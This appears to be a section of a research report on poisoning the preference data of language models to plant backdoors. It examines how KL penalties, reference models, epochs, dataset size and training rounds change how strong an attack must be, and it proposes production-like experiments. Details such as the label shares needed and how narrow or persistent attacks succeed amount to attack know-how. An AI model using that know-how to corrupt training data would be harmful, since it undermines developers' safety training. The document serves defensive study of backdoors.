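When the reference model is clean, a tight penalty makes an attack look harder than it would be in production. The next table shows the reward gap needed to raise harmful answers from 0.1% to half of all responses after full training. It also shows the share of labels on triggered prompts that must favour the harmful answer to create that gap, assuming the reward model matches the labels exactly.

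| KL coefficient | Where it was used | Reward gap needed | Labels that must favour the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 2.07 | 89% |
| 0.1 | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.69 | 67% |
| 0.02 | InstructGPT | 0.14 | 53% |
| 0.001 | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 0.007 | 50.2% |

At the two production values, the penalty would be so weak that almost any consistent preference for the harmful answer would be enough to overcome it. In an experiment at 0.3, 5% poisoned comparisons failed to produce a backdoor when the SFT data was clean, but the penalty may have contributed to that failure. It is therefore risky to conclude from this experiment that PPO resists poisoned reward models.

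A lower KL coefficient might not have changed that result, though, because the policy may have produced too few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. The bias is therefore largest in long runs, or when the policy already produces the target behaviour fairly often.

A poisoned reference reverses the bias, because the penalty then helps preserve the backdoor. In the earlier example, where the reference answers harmfully 90% of the time, the reward model must score refusals 0.66 points higher than harmful answers to make them the majority at a KL coefficient of 0.3, but only 0.04 points higher at InstructGPT's 0.02. The combined attack on SFT and preference data may therefore have been easier at 0.3 than at a production value, at least where the poisoned reward model scored the two kinds of answer almost equally. The choice of 0.3 may thus have exaggerated the contrast between the failed reward-model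 attack and the successful combined attack.

The studies also made it unusually easy to poison the reference model through its SFT data. An annotator who supplies comparisons may be unable to alter that data, which often comes from other people or another model. Results that depend on poisoning both the SFT data and the preference data overstate what such an annotator could do.

### Epochs and the size of the dataset

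With 4% random poison, Pathmanathan and colleagues saw almost no backdoor after two epochs and a clear one after five. Olmo 3's DPO stage lasts one epoch. That suggests the five-epoch results overstate the risk, but this depends on whether we hold constant the attacker's share of the data or the number of poisoned comparisons.

In their dataset, 4% is 1,701 comparisons, or about 8,500 exposures over five epochs. In Olmo 3's largest DPO dataset, which has 260,000 pairs, 4% would be 10,400 comparisons, each used once. The production model would train on slightly more poisoned examples, and more varied ones. At the same poisoning rate, five epochs on a small dataset may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for one epoch on a large one.

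An attacker with a fixed supply of labels is much weaker. The same 1,701 comparisons would make up 0.65% of the larger dataset, and the model would see each only once, so the small experiment overstates the risk, perhaps by a lot. A single annotator is probably closer to this case, because one person's output doesn't grow when the developer hires more people. A group of malicious accounts or a compromised annotation company could be closer to the first case.

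Most attack studies also train only on the harmless portion of Anthropic's data. A production dataset mixes safety with coding, writing and many other subjects. If the poison affects only safety prompts, its share of the safety comparisons may matter more than its share of the whole dataset. Similarly, Rando and Tramèr's poison worked at a lower overall rate when they confined it to one topic. The overall poisoning rate can therefore understate the strength of a narrow attack.

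### Repeated rounds

The attack studies on preference data mostly test one round with a fixed reference, but Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In theory, six fully trained rounds at a beta of 0.1 would let the policy move as far from the original reference as one round at 0.017, if the reference were updated to the latest policy each time and the same poisoned reward applied in every round. Under the same conditions, the three rounds for OLMo 2 13B would be equivalent to one round at about 0.019, less than a fifth of the 0.1 that Ai2 used in the final round.

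A single-round experiment therefore understates the danger from an attacker who contributes to every round. It may overstate the danger from an attacker who contributes only once, because later training on similar prompts can suppress the backdoor. Developers also change the data between rounds, and each Llama 3 round included new supervised training, so the theoretical figures are closer to limits on what a persistent attack could achieve than to predictions.

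DeepSeek-R1's training reset the reference model often and used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the reference restrained the final policy very little. DeepSeek instead limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit the reward model. An attack study that copied the coefficient but not this limit would overstate how much a poisoned reward model could do.

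### How to test production-like settings

A faithful test should start from a published recipe whose developer has released the checkpoints and data. Olmo 3's recipe is a good candidate for testing DPO. The experimenter would first reproduce the clean result, then add a poisoned dataset from an existing study and change one setting at a time.

*GroupDPO* (2026) comes close to the clean half of such a test. It reports mathematics scores for Olmo 3's 7B SFT model after training at several values of beta with a supervised loss and a version of DPO that compares groups of responses. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, at an earlier checkpoint and at the end of the run.

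| Beta | Earlier checkpoint | Score there | Score at step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Step 500 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 5 | Step 600 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 10 | Step 600 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 15 | Step 1,100 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

At the earlier checkpoints, beta made almost no difference to mathematics scores. By the end, the runs with lower betas had lost about 4 points. At beta 2 without the supervised loss, the score fell from 38.2 to zero. An experimenter who compared attack success only at the final step would be comparing an intact model with a damaged one. The scores also suggest that a developer could raise beta severalfold with little loss in mathematics, but they don't measure helpfulness in conversation, which preference data mostly trains.

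The full test would need these parts:

- **Coefficients.** For PPO, a sweep from 0.001 to 0.3 would cover both the early production values and the attack studies. For length-normalised DPO, a sweep from 1 to 50 would extend well beyond Olmo 3's value in both directions. The reward scale, KL estimator and learning rate should stay fixed within each sweep.
- **References.** Each coefficient needs a run with a clean reference and one with a reference that carries the same backdoor. Some runs should start from one checkpoint and use the other as the reference, to separate the penalty from exploration.
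- **Amount of poison.** The experimenter should hold the poisoning rate constant in one series and the number of poisoned comparisons constant in another, with datasets of at least two sizes.
- **Rounds.** A smaller series should repeat the training three or more times with fresh data, once with the original reference and once with resets. The attacker should contribute to every round in some runs and only to the first in others.
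- **KL divergence.** The experimenter should measure it in nats per response on triggered and clean prompts separately, always from the original checkpoint, and also from the current reference if that has moved.
- **Later stages.** Where the recipe continues with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the experimenter should measure attack success again afterwards.

The most important comparison is between models that have gained equally in helpfulness. The experimenter would save checkpoints throughout each run, score them on ordinary prompts with a judge trained without the poisoned data, and compare attack success between checkpoints with the same gain. If a tightly constrained run never reaches that gain, the shortfall is the helpfulness lost to the constraint.

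Two arguments from earlier sections lead to different predictions. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. If that also holds for backdoors, every coefficient should give the same attack success at equal helpfulness, and a tighter penalty would have no advantage over a shorter run. But the optimal-policy formula suggests that a larger coefficient could suppress a rare harmful answer while keeping most of the ordinary improvement, as in the worked example.

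Telling these predictions apart will take many runs because results vary so much near the point where an attack starts to work. Pallakonda and colleagues saw results there range from 23% to 99.7% across random seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. With that much variation, detecting a 20-point difference in results between two coefficients with the usual statistical power would take about 50 runs at each.

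A design that uses less compute would vary the amount of poison and estimate, for each KL coefficient, the poisoning rate at which half of the runs produce a backdoor. Every run would then help to locate that threshold. The experimenter could use a small model for most of the sweep and a few runs of a larger one to check that the threshold moves in the same direction when the coefficient changes.
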